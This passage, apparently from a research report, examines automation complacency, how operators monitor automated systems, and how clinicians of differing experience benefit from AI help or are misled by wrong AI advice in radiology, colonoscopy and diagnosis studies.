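If missing a failure is as bad as making 50 glances, participants should look every ten seconds with either version of the software. If it is only as bad as making five, they should ignore the gauges with either version. They should treat the two versions differently only in the middle row. People who check equally often at both levels of reliability are therefore not necessarily making a mistake. The instructions described by Parasuraman and colleagues did not specify how bad a missed failure was, so we cannot tell which row applied.

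Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a fuller model of the best way to divide attention in this kind of simulation. In their model, too, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but became more efficient over time. They considered this inconsistent with the idea that complacency explained the participants' poor monitoring.

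By the same formula, driving requires much closer monitoring. Suppose a partly automated car follows the wrong line without warning once every 1,000 km, and the driver has two seconds to correct it. At 110 km/h, the chance that the driver will see the car going wrong on any given glance at the road is about 1 in 16,000. But glancing takes almost no effort and a crash may kill someone, so the driver should look at least every two seconds, even though almost every time nothing will be wrong. A low failure rate justifies less monitoring only if the harm from a failure is also limited.

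Some faults last until somebody finds them, and then the sensible checking rate changes more gradually. Suppose a hospital audits its scan-reading software every *T* days. An audit costs *k*, hidden faults arise λ times a day on average, and each day with an undetected fault costs *D*. A fault lasts about *T*/2 days before the next audit, so the average daily cost is *k*/*T* + λ*DT*/2. This is lowest when

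*T* = √(2*k*/(λ*D*))

If faults arise once a year and a day with a fault costs as much as ten audits, the hospital should audit about every eight or nine days. If faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval is only ten times longer, or about 85 days.

Operators rarely know the failure rate that such formulas require. After 3,000 km without a lane failure, a driver can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about one per 1,000 km. A driver who has been told that the system almost never fails may have good reason to believe it and still monitor less than the real failure rate warrants. That driver is complacent in the sense used here, but the fault may lie with whoever supplied the information. Merritt and colleagues cite evidence that complacency is more likely when operators get no explanation of the automation's behaviour, which supports Moray and Inagaki's point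 about design.

In the original experiment, the group with alternating reliability provides a rough benchmark for judging whether the constant-reliability group was complacent, because both had the same equipment and instructions. The alternating group caught more failures, and its steering and fuel management were not significantly worse, so the constant-reliability group could apparently have watched the gauges more without doing much worse at the other tasks. The experiment was small, though, and in another experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues ran with the same tasks, fuel management varied so much between people that a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

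The constant-reliability group still lagged behind in the last 20 minutes, which is harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort. The software no longer detected anything, so a fault needed a response every 37.5 seconds on average, and a glance was worthwhile if missing a fault was worse than the effort of about four glances.

### Measuring how much operators check

Catch rates alone cannot distinguish complacency from reasonable trust, so researchers also try to observe how operators check the machine's advice. One method is to record whether operators open the information they need to verify it. For example, if an AI recommends a drug dose, a doctor may need the patient's weight, kidney function and current medicines to verify it. A doctor who opens two of the three before accepting the dose has checked 67% of what was necessary. This measure works even when the advice is right, so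 researchers don't have to wait for an error. The benchmark is the optimal amount of monitoring. Merritt and colleagues credit Bahner and others (2008) with proposing to define complacency by comparing an operator's actual monitoring with that amount.

However, full verification is not always best. If the AI's errors are very rare and mild, a doctor may reasonably accept some doses unchecked. A log of opened files also does not show whether the doctor understood them.

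Eye tracking suits tasks in which the information is always on display. Merritt and colleagues describe a study by Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) in which operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Where operators look is more direct evidence of reduced monitoring than a missed error is. But moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, did not eliminate complacency in studies by two other research teams.

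People can look at something without thinking about it. Casner and Schooler (2015) found that pilots had an almost irresistible urge to let their thoughts drift in the cockpit. Mumaw and Billman consider eye tracking useful for evaluating how pilots monitor their instruments, but warn against using it alone (*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*). Gaze alerts in cars have the same limitation, because drivers can look at the road while thinking about something else.

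Another test is to let people work with automation that has never failed and see how they respond when it first does. This is close to what happens in an accident, but each person can have only one first failure. If 12 of 24 operators miss it, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 31% to 69%. A single response is also weak evidence about an individual. In the flight simulation, a participant who looked every 20 seconds would miss half of the failures, so one miss could not show whether someone looked that often or never looked.

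Agreement with the machine is even weaker evidence of complacency. If clinicians disagree with a hospital AI less often over time, they may be checking its output less, or they may have learned when it is right.

### Questionnaires

It would be cheaper to identify complacent operators before they start work. The Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993, asks people how far they agree with 16 statements. For example, it asks whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller, and whether they think automatic landing systems have made air travel safer. These statements are mainly about trust. Someone could agree with all of them and still check every output, or distrust a machine but be too busy to watch it.

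Merritt and colleagues tested the scale on 475 online workers, using the 12 statements they could obtain. The original analysis, based on 139 people, had grouped the statements into four attitudes: confidence, reliance, trust and safety. That grouping and a version treating the whole scale as a single trait both fitted the new data poorly, scoring 0.71 and 0.76 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit.

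The ten statements in their revised questionnaire formed two separate scales. One concerns using automation to lighten a heavy workload. The other concerns monitoring, and includes the statement that automation does not usually need much attention while it is running. Scores on the 1993 questionnaire correlated at 0.54 with the workload scale but at only 0.05 with the monitoring scale, so they were almost unrelated to people's attitudes towards monitoring.

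Merritt and colleagues tested whether the scales predict behaviour by asking the same people how often they would check on automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. People who thought monitoring less necessary said they would do less of it, with a regression coefficient of −0.42. The old questionnaire's coefficient was −0.17, which was not statistically significant, and the workload scale added nothing to the prediction.

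That is weak evidence about behaviour, because people who say that monitoring is unnecessary are likely to say moments later that they would not monitor. Another of the imagined situations was supervising the autopilot in a passenger jet, which few respondents are likely to have done. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that people may monitor more when the stakes are real, and they recommend testing the scale with eye tracking or actual automation failures. They also point out that nobody had tested the assumption behind a general questionnaire, that the same people are complacent with every kind of technology. Several studies of the older scale found that its scores correlated with task performance and error detection. Neither questionnaire can show whether a particular operator is monitoring enough, because neither accounts for how often the system fails or how much harm a failure would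 do.

### Attention as a common cause

The most influential account of complacency explains it by attention rather than character. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. People who have manual and automated tasks at the same time tend to favour the manual ones. As Merritt and colleagues note, Parasuraman and Manzey accept that this strategy may be rational, particularly when the automation is highly reliable. By their definition, operators are complacent only if they monitor the system less than some standard demands and performance suffers as a result.

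The overlap is clearest in omission errors. A radiologist who skims the regions that the software left unmarked may miss a bleed there, and both terms describe what happened. Inattention can also contribute to commission errors. If the software marks a harmless calcification as bleeding, the radiologist may accept the mark without checking a scan from a year earlier that shows the same spot.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices. This does not mean that the effects are equally large in both groups, or that experts miss as many errors. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. These findings leave open whether better-designed training can reduce either.

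Later results support the emphasis on attention. Merritt and colleagues found that attitudes to monitoring were largely separate from a general readiness to trust machines, which fits the idea that people can fail to monitor a system for reasons other than trust. But inattention does not explain every failure. Some of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study looked in the right place but did not recognise what they had found.

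Researchers can distinguish a failure to check from a problem of skill or judgement if they record what the operator looked at. An operator who follows wrong advice without opening the contradicting information has failed to check. If the operator opens it and still follows the advice, the cause is more likely to be skill or judgement. Testing the same operator on similar cases without the machine can then help to tell skill from judgement, because an operator who gets them right alone probably has the necessary skill.

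Users of AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own, are in a position much like that of the simulator participants. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals, and that it produces material faster than they can review it. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and users develop "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper draws on other people's research and does not measure how often this happens.

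Quick approval can also be reasonable. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, 95 times to read a file and five times to delete data or make a payment. A user who quickly approves the harmless requests and studies the other five is dividing attention sensibly. A user who approves all 100 within a second each is probably complacent, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Their average approval times might differ by only a few seconds, so a supervisor would have to compare how long each user spends on the dangerous requests.

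## Which clinicians gain most from AI help?

Two clinicians who check an AI's output equally carefully can still benefit from it to very different degrees. Many studies of medical AI have found that the least experienced clinicians gain most, but larger and more recent studies have had more mixed results. If the earlier finding is generally true, hospitals should give AI to their trainees first, and a clinician's skill would matter less once the AI is there.

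### Experience and room to improve

A 2025 review by Zhao, Packer and colleagues, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pooled studies in which readers looked for cancer on scans with and without AI. Readers with less than five years' experience found 62% of cancers alone and 77% with AI. Those with five to nine years went from 63% to 77%, and those with ten years or more from 77% to 85%. With AI, the least experienced group found about the same share of cancers as the most experienced group did without it.

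The veterans also had less to gain, since they missed 23% of cancers without AI while the beginners missed 38%. AI removed about 35% of the veterans' misses and about 39% of the beginners', so the proportional benefit was nearly the same. These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cancers beginners detected without AI was 44% to 77%, and many of the studies had only one reader in an experience group.

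Results across medicine conflict. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the studies that compared performance gains, nine found similar gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts. Some studies defined expertise by years of practice and others by level of training. Similar gains could also mean little gain, as at least two of the nine studies, one of radiologists and one of physicians using a chatbot, found no average improvement.

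A small calculation shows how such results can differ. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and an AI is right in 90% of cases, with errors unrelated to the reader's. The AI can help only where it is right and the reader is wrong, and can do harm only where the reverse is true. In the table, a reader with poor judgement switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements. A reader with good judgement switches in 70% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 20% of those where it is wrong.

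| | Weaker reader | Stronger reader |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 80% | 92% |
| Reader wrong, AI right | 18% | 7.2% |
| Reader right, AI wrong | 8% | 9.2% |
| Right with AI, poor judgement | 85% | 91% |
| Right with AI, good judgement | 91% | 95.2% |

If judgement is equal, the weaker reader gains more from AI help. The weaker reader gains 5 or 11 points, while the stronger one loses a point or gains about three. But a weak reader who is sure of being right, and who switches to the AI's answer in only 15% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 5% of those where it is wrong, gains just 2.3 points. A study that sorts clinicians by experience alone groups together people whose judgement differs in this way.

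### The chest X-ray experiments

The most detailed evidence on individual clinicians comes from Collab-CXR, a public dataset from experiments that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In these experiments, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. They sometimes saw only the image, and sometimes also saw the AI's probability for each finding, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and based its predictions on the image alone.

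The experiments had three designs, each with its own weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients with and without AI, so they could not remember a case from an earlier reading, but the experiment could not compare one radiologist's readings of the same patient with and without AI. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of any one patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it, so the effect of the AI cannot be separated from the effect of a second look.

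Many chest findings have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each finding, and counted it as present if their average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in these studies means agreement with that panel.

The AI distinguished patients with a finding from those without it better than 78% of the radiologists did, but showing them its predictions did not improve their assessments on average. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Clinical history was more helpful, bringing their probabilities about 4% closer to the panel's verdict.

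The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI helped when the radiologist was unsure and when it gave a high-confidence prediction that a finding was absent. It did harm when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was there and when the AI's prediction was in the uncertain middle range.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

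log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The AI evidence is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the AI's output is if the finding is present than if it is absent. An ideal reader sets both *b* and *d* to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to the reader's own knowledge. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view (*b* less than *d*) and mistakenly treated its evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same image.

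Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is four times as likely with the disease as without it. If that were independent evidence, the odds would become 4 to 4, or 50%. But if the AI reacted mostly to the same shadow, its output might be only 1.5 times as likely with the disease once the radiologist has accounted for the shadow. The odds should then be 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice may order treatment that the evidence does not support.

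Double counting is the more dangerous of the two mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues show that a reader who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so the advice helps overall. Double counting, however, can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Underweighting also appears outside radiology. In a separate experiment and a reanalysis of the radiologists' data, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people kept giving weight to their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate.

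In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined how AI changed the readings of 140 of the radiologists. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14. With AI, one radiologist's error rose by 1.3 and another's fell by 1.4. These individual differences were large compared with the average effect, which was near zero.

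Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not explain these differences, either separately or together. When a model combined all three, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09.

Readers' unaided error did not reliably predict how much they gained from AI either. Yu and colleagues measured error and gain on different patients, because measuring both on the same patients creates a false link through regression to the mean. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, they found a strong and highly significant link. This mistake may partly explain some earlier reports that weaker readers gain most.

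Radiologists who made smaller errors without AI generally also made smaller errors with it. But the same radiologist can rank high on accuracy with AI and low on improvement from it, or the reverse. Accuracy with AI matters to a hospital deciding who should read difficult scans, while improvement matters to one deciding where to spend money on software.

### Knowing one's own accuracy

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) proposed that how much people benefit from AI depends on how well they know their own accuracy, as well as on their ability. Yu and colleagues did not test this in radiologists, but Caplin and colleagues tested it on 732 members of the public, who judged from 160 photographs whether people were over 21. Some participants saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people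 working alone, and participants knew that it was better than average.

AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from a base of about 65.5%. People one standard deviation more accurate than average gained 2.2 points less, while those whose calibration was one standard deviation better than average gained 1.4 points more. People with low ability but good calibration gained the most, nearly 10 points, because they knew they were bad at the task and let the AI help.

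About 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. More confident people did relatively badly on photographs that the AI got right, presumably because they overruled it, while less confident people did relatively badly on those it got wrong. People of low ability also tended to be poorly calibrated, so many of those who could have gained most from the AI did not. Caplin and colleagues estimated that AI narrowed the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of accuracy from 5.8 to 3.9 points, and that perfect calibration would narrow it to 2.3.

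Guessing ages is a long way from reading X-rays, so Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among all 227 radiologists in Collab-CXR. Martin turned each probability into a yes-or-no answer and a level of confidence. A radiologist who gives a finding a 20% probability is answering "absent" with 80% confidence. The two traits are then

ability = share of unaided answers that match the panel

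calibration = −|average confidence − ability|

A perfect calibration score is therefore zero, and a gap in either direction makes the score negative. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin calculated each radiologist's traits without data from the patient used to measure the gain.

Average accuracy over 15 findings was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of 0.52 points. Many of these findings are rare, which makes 90% accuracy easier to reach. In a model that included both accuracy and calibration, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate improved by 0.69 points less, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated improved by 0.49 points more. Both coefficients are about as large as the average gain. The table lists the coefficients from Martin's main models and from parts of the sample, with p-values in brackets.

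| Radiologists and model | Ability | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All 227, ability only | −0.34 (0.052) | |
| All 227, calibration only | | −0.01 (0.96) |
| All 227, both traits | −0.69 (0.005) | +0.49 (0.026) |
| First design, 159, both traits | −0.75 (0.061) | +0.48 (0.17) |
| Second design, 33, both traits | −0.41 (0.004) | +0.15 (0.30) |
| Third design, 35, both traits | −0.70 (0.052) | +0.81 (0.009) |
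| Subsample of 140, both traits | −0.43 (0.20) | +0.34 (0.25) |

Calibration on its own has no relationship with the gain from AI help, because accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated. The coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the two traits. Higher accuracy goes with a smaller gain and better calibration with a larger one, so examining either trait alone obscures its relationship with the gain. A hospital that selected its best-calibrated radiologists without considering their accuracy should therefore not expect them to gain more than their colleagues.

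Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because the formula for calibration includes ability. Among overconfident radiologists of equal ability, the better calibrated are the less confident. Martin also tried two other measures of calibration. One kept the sign of the gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence counted in opposite directions, and the other compared stated probabilities with outcomes in ten bands. Neither had a statistically significant relationship with the gain.

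The estimated effects have the same sign in every part of the sample, which supports the theory. But when each of the three designs is analysed alone, the calibration result is significant only in the one where radiologists saw each X-ray a second time. Well-calibrated readers may be better at using a second look, with or without AI. Neither trait has a significant result in the subsample of 140, which may closely match the radiologists Yu and colleagues studied. Martin co-authored the earlier study by Caplin and colleagues, and did not preregister the analysis.

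The evidence for Caplin and colleagues' account is therefore good in lay people guessing ages and suggestive in radiologists. Even if the account is right, we can predict little from it about a single reading, because gains on individual patients varied with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, about 19 times the calibration coefficient.

### Colonoscopy and mammography

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for polyps in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks possible polyps on the live video. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. It is a useful measure of performance because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later.

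The US Veterans Health Administration installed computer-aided detection (CADe) devices at randomly selected facilities. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 control facilities. The net difference was about 4.9 percentage points in ordinary practice, across more than 100,000 colonoscopies after the devices arrived.

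Dominitz and colleagues divided endoscopists into five groups by their earlier detection rates and found no association between group and the effect of CADe. If the device mainly made up for low skill, the group with the lowest rates should have gained most. It may not have because weaker endoscopists may overlook more polyps on the screen, which CADe can mark, but may also leave more of the bowel wall off camera, where CADe cannot help.

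Other trials seem to contradict this. In one, CADe brought no significant benefit to expert endoscopists examining 733 people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, gives detection rates of 31% without AI and 34% with it. Robert Hüneburg, the trial's first author, suggested that CADe may add little to examinations that are already high-quality.

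The trial cannot establish whether that is right. A rough 95% confidence interval for the three-point difference runs from about −4 to +10 points, which easily includes the gain in the Veterans study. The trial also had no inexperienced endoscopists to compare with the experts, and it found no evidence that the effect differed from one expert to another.

In a Danish study, only the expert endoscopists appeared to benefit from AI. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) compared 400 patients examined with AI with 395 examined without it. Endoscopists who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies found adenomas in 59.9% of patients when using AI and 47.3% without it. Less experienced endoscopists showed no significant improvement.

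The less experienced endoscopists probably benefited too. The detection rate for all endoscopists together rose by 12.5 points, almost the same as the experts' 12.6. If experts did a similar share of the examinations in both groups, the less experienced endoscopists must also have gained roughly 12 points, and their gain probably missed significance because they had too few patients. On this reading, the benefit did not depend much on experience in the Danish trial, as in the Veterans study.

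A larger trial, in breast screening, covered about 106,000 women in Sweden (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. This is strong evidence of an average benefit. But because the trial randomised women and compared two ways of running a screening programme, it does not show whether AI helped the most skilled radiologists more, the least skilled more, or all of them equally.

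### Doctors with language models

AI that reads medical images marks or scores what it finds, but a doctor using a language model also has to decide what to ask and how to interpret a long answer. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written diagnostic cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone scored far higher than either group.

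Later trials have been more favourable, though results are still mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports that one randomised trial found a modest improvement when doctors used GPT-4 for patient-care decisions that unfolded in stages. More recent work suggests that gains may depend more on training doctors to use AI, or on a workflow built for collaboration, than on access alone.

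In their own experiment, Cusacovich and colleagues had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, they included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it. The gain in first-attempt accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant.

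This comparison was set up more favourably for the AI than the 2024 one. The cases were deliberately hard, and doctors without AI could not look anything up, so part of the 12.3-point gain may come from having any reference at all. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the study's affiliations.

The study also found the largest gains among the weakest doctors, but this may reflect how it measured ability. Doctors in the lowest quarter of unaided accuracy improved by 34.8 points, those in the next quarter by 10.7, and those in the top half showed no clear change. Cusacovich and colleagues measured ability on the same unaided consultations that they used to calculate the gain, which Yu and colleagues had shown to be misleading. Each doctor had only 5 to 13 of these consultations, so a competent doctor who was unlucky in six of them would land in the bottom group and then appear to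 improve greatly with AI. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for later studies.

### When a clinician adds to a stronger AI

Most of these studies test whether AI improves clinicians' performance. When the AI outperforms the clinician, it also makes sense to test whether adding the clinician improves on the AI alone. In the age-guessing experiment, 68% of the people with AI help would have done better by copying its answer every time. In the simulated consultations, doctors with the assistant did not perform significantly better or worse than the assistant alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference either way.

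In the earlier table, the weaker reader and the AI disagree on 26% of cases. Of every 26 disagreements, the AI is right in 18 and the reader in 8. To beat the AI, the reader must therefore be more than 2.25 times (18/8) as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one when they disagree. A reader with good judgement keeps 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.7, and the pair reaches 91% accuracy, compared with 90% for the AI alone. With poor judgement the ratio is 1, and the pair reaches only 85%.

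Real ratios can be much lower. The people in Berger and colleagues' data mostly stuck with their first answer whether or not the AI was right, and their ratio was only about 1.2. People like that would improve on an AI only if it were right in fewer than 55% of disagreements, and so hardly better than they were.

Better calibration might raise the ratio. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who received help calibrating their self-confidence outperformed an AI with 75% accuracy, and people without this help did not. But the calibrated group was already more accurate than the AI before seeing its suggestions, at 78%.

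A clinician can still contribute by knowing something that the AI does not. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that ideally combining a radiologist's assessment with the AI's would give an area under the curve of 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, some of it from the clinical history, but they lost the benefit when they combined it with the AI's prediction themselves.

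Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists keep making these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few should go to a radiologist with AI help. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would be worth reading with AI help. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that study, and the physician Eric Topol have also argued for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists.

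Separating the roles would spare radiologists from judging the AI's advice, but it would also remove the person who might catch the AI's errors on the cases left to it. How much harm that does depends on what the radiologist knows that the AI does not. The AI in Collab-CXR was given only the X-ray. An AI that also had the patient's notes and laboratory results would reduce the radiologist's advantage, and more of the radiologist's remaining contribution would come from spotting the AI's mistakes in interpreting the image.

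## Does expertise protect a clinician when the AI is wrong?

AI errors are usually too rare to affect a clinician's average results much, so researchers test clinicians by giving them advice that is known to be wrong. In most of these experiments, experienced clinicians follow wrong advice less often than beginners, but they still follow it often. They do better partly because they are more likely to know the right answer before the AI gives its own.

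### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has become the standard example. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the scale breast radiologists use to grade how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI's suggestion, though the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

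The table shows the share of mammograms each group rated correctly. The last column combines the two rates for a set of 28 correct and 12 incorrect suggestions.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced group did better than that, by about one percentage point. When the AI suggested a higher category than the true one, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests,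 inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

These figures don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. They compare different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. They also compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with no suggestions. Suppose a radiologist would get 60% of some cases right alone, 80% with correct suggestions and 40% with wrong ones. The difference between correct and wrong suggestions is 40 percentage points, but wrong suggestions lower the radiologist's accuracy by only 20 points. The other 20 points are the improvement from correct suggestions.

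*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of this research, adds that the suggestions in the experiment were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Radiologists who notice several errors in an hour should become more suspicious, so the experiment may understate how readily they would follow a wrong suggestion from software that rarely errs. It may also overstate the problem, because a real system's mistakes may be easier to spot, and a radiologist deciding whether to send a real patient home may look for longer. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it does not show how often that will happen in a hospital.

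### Eardrums with and without AI

A Swedish study recorded diagnoses made without AI, which are needed to measure the harm from wrong AI advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 medical students and primary care doctors 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. Participants decided whether each ear was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from a fictitious AI that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

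Correct advice improved accuracy in every group. The table covers only the three photographs with wrong advice. The automation-bias ratio is the number of correct first answers that participants abandoned divided by the number they kept. The last column converts this ratio into a percentage.

| Clinical experience | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI | Automation-bias ratio | Right first answers abandoned |
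|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 5 years or less | 40% | 24% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 0.9 | 47% |

Hedman and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that the most experienced doctors were not misled by the AI. They interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI is misleading people, but these doctors' ratio of 0.9 means that they abandoned nine right answers for every ten they kept. The doctors' accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than in any other group, because they had more right answers to lose.

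Experience helped mainly by making the first answer more likely to be right. The most experienced doctors were 21 points ahead of the students without AI and 19 points ahead when the AI was wrong. They had a smaller advantage in resisting bad advice, which led them to abandon 47% of their right answers, compared with 58% for the students. The two groups therefore differed clearly in skill and modestly in judgement, as this report uses those terms.

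Some participants would have changed their answers on a second viewing anyway. By the study's counts, they abandoned about 9% of their correct first answers even when the AI agreed with them. When the AI disagreed, they abandoned 54% across all groups, so the wrong advice probably caused most of those changes.

Three photographs are a small sample of AI errors, and these three were unusually hard. Without AI, participants diagnosed them correctly 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. Guessing among the three possible diagnoses would give about 33%, so most students probably knew little that could help them resist the AI. The study also grouped doctors by years of clinical work, which may be a poor measure of how many eardrums they had examined. Participants did not seem to notice that they were doing worse. Their average confidence on these photographs was 3.2 out of 6 both before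 and after they saw the AI's advice.

### Training in the task itself

The strongest evidence that expertise protects clinicians comes from a study that compared levels of specialist training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 residents training to become radiologists. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

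The residents read 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. Comparing judgements of the same case with right and wrong advice avoids confusing the effect of the advice with the difficulty of the case.

The early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's advice was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively. The difference was largest for cancers, where the wrong advice understated the risk. In those cases, the early-stage residents' score fell from 92% with right advice to 48% with wrong advice, while the advanced residents' score rose from 88% to 96%. After adjustment for case type, the advanced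 residents' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.09 times those of the early-stage residents (95% confidence interval 0.03 to about 0.3).

The advanced residents were also better at telling the AI's correct estimates from its wrong ones. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage residents. Greater suspicion of the AI alone would not explain this difference, because the advanced residents were more confident in it when it was right.

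But these errors were easier to recognise than they would be in a clinic, because the residents read written descriptions of the findings instead of viewing images. If a report describes an irregular mass with spiky edges, a trained reader knows that a low cancer risk must be wrong. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to find the mass first. About half of the estimates were wrong, typically by 41 percentage points from a suitable estimate. The advanced residents differed from the others in both seniority and breast training, so the study cannot show which of the two protected them. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues doubt that training level alone is a sufficient safeguard.

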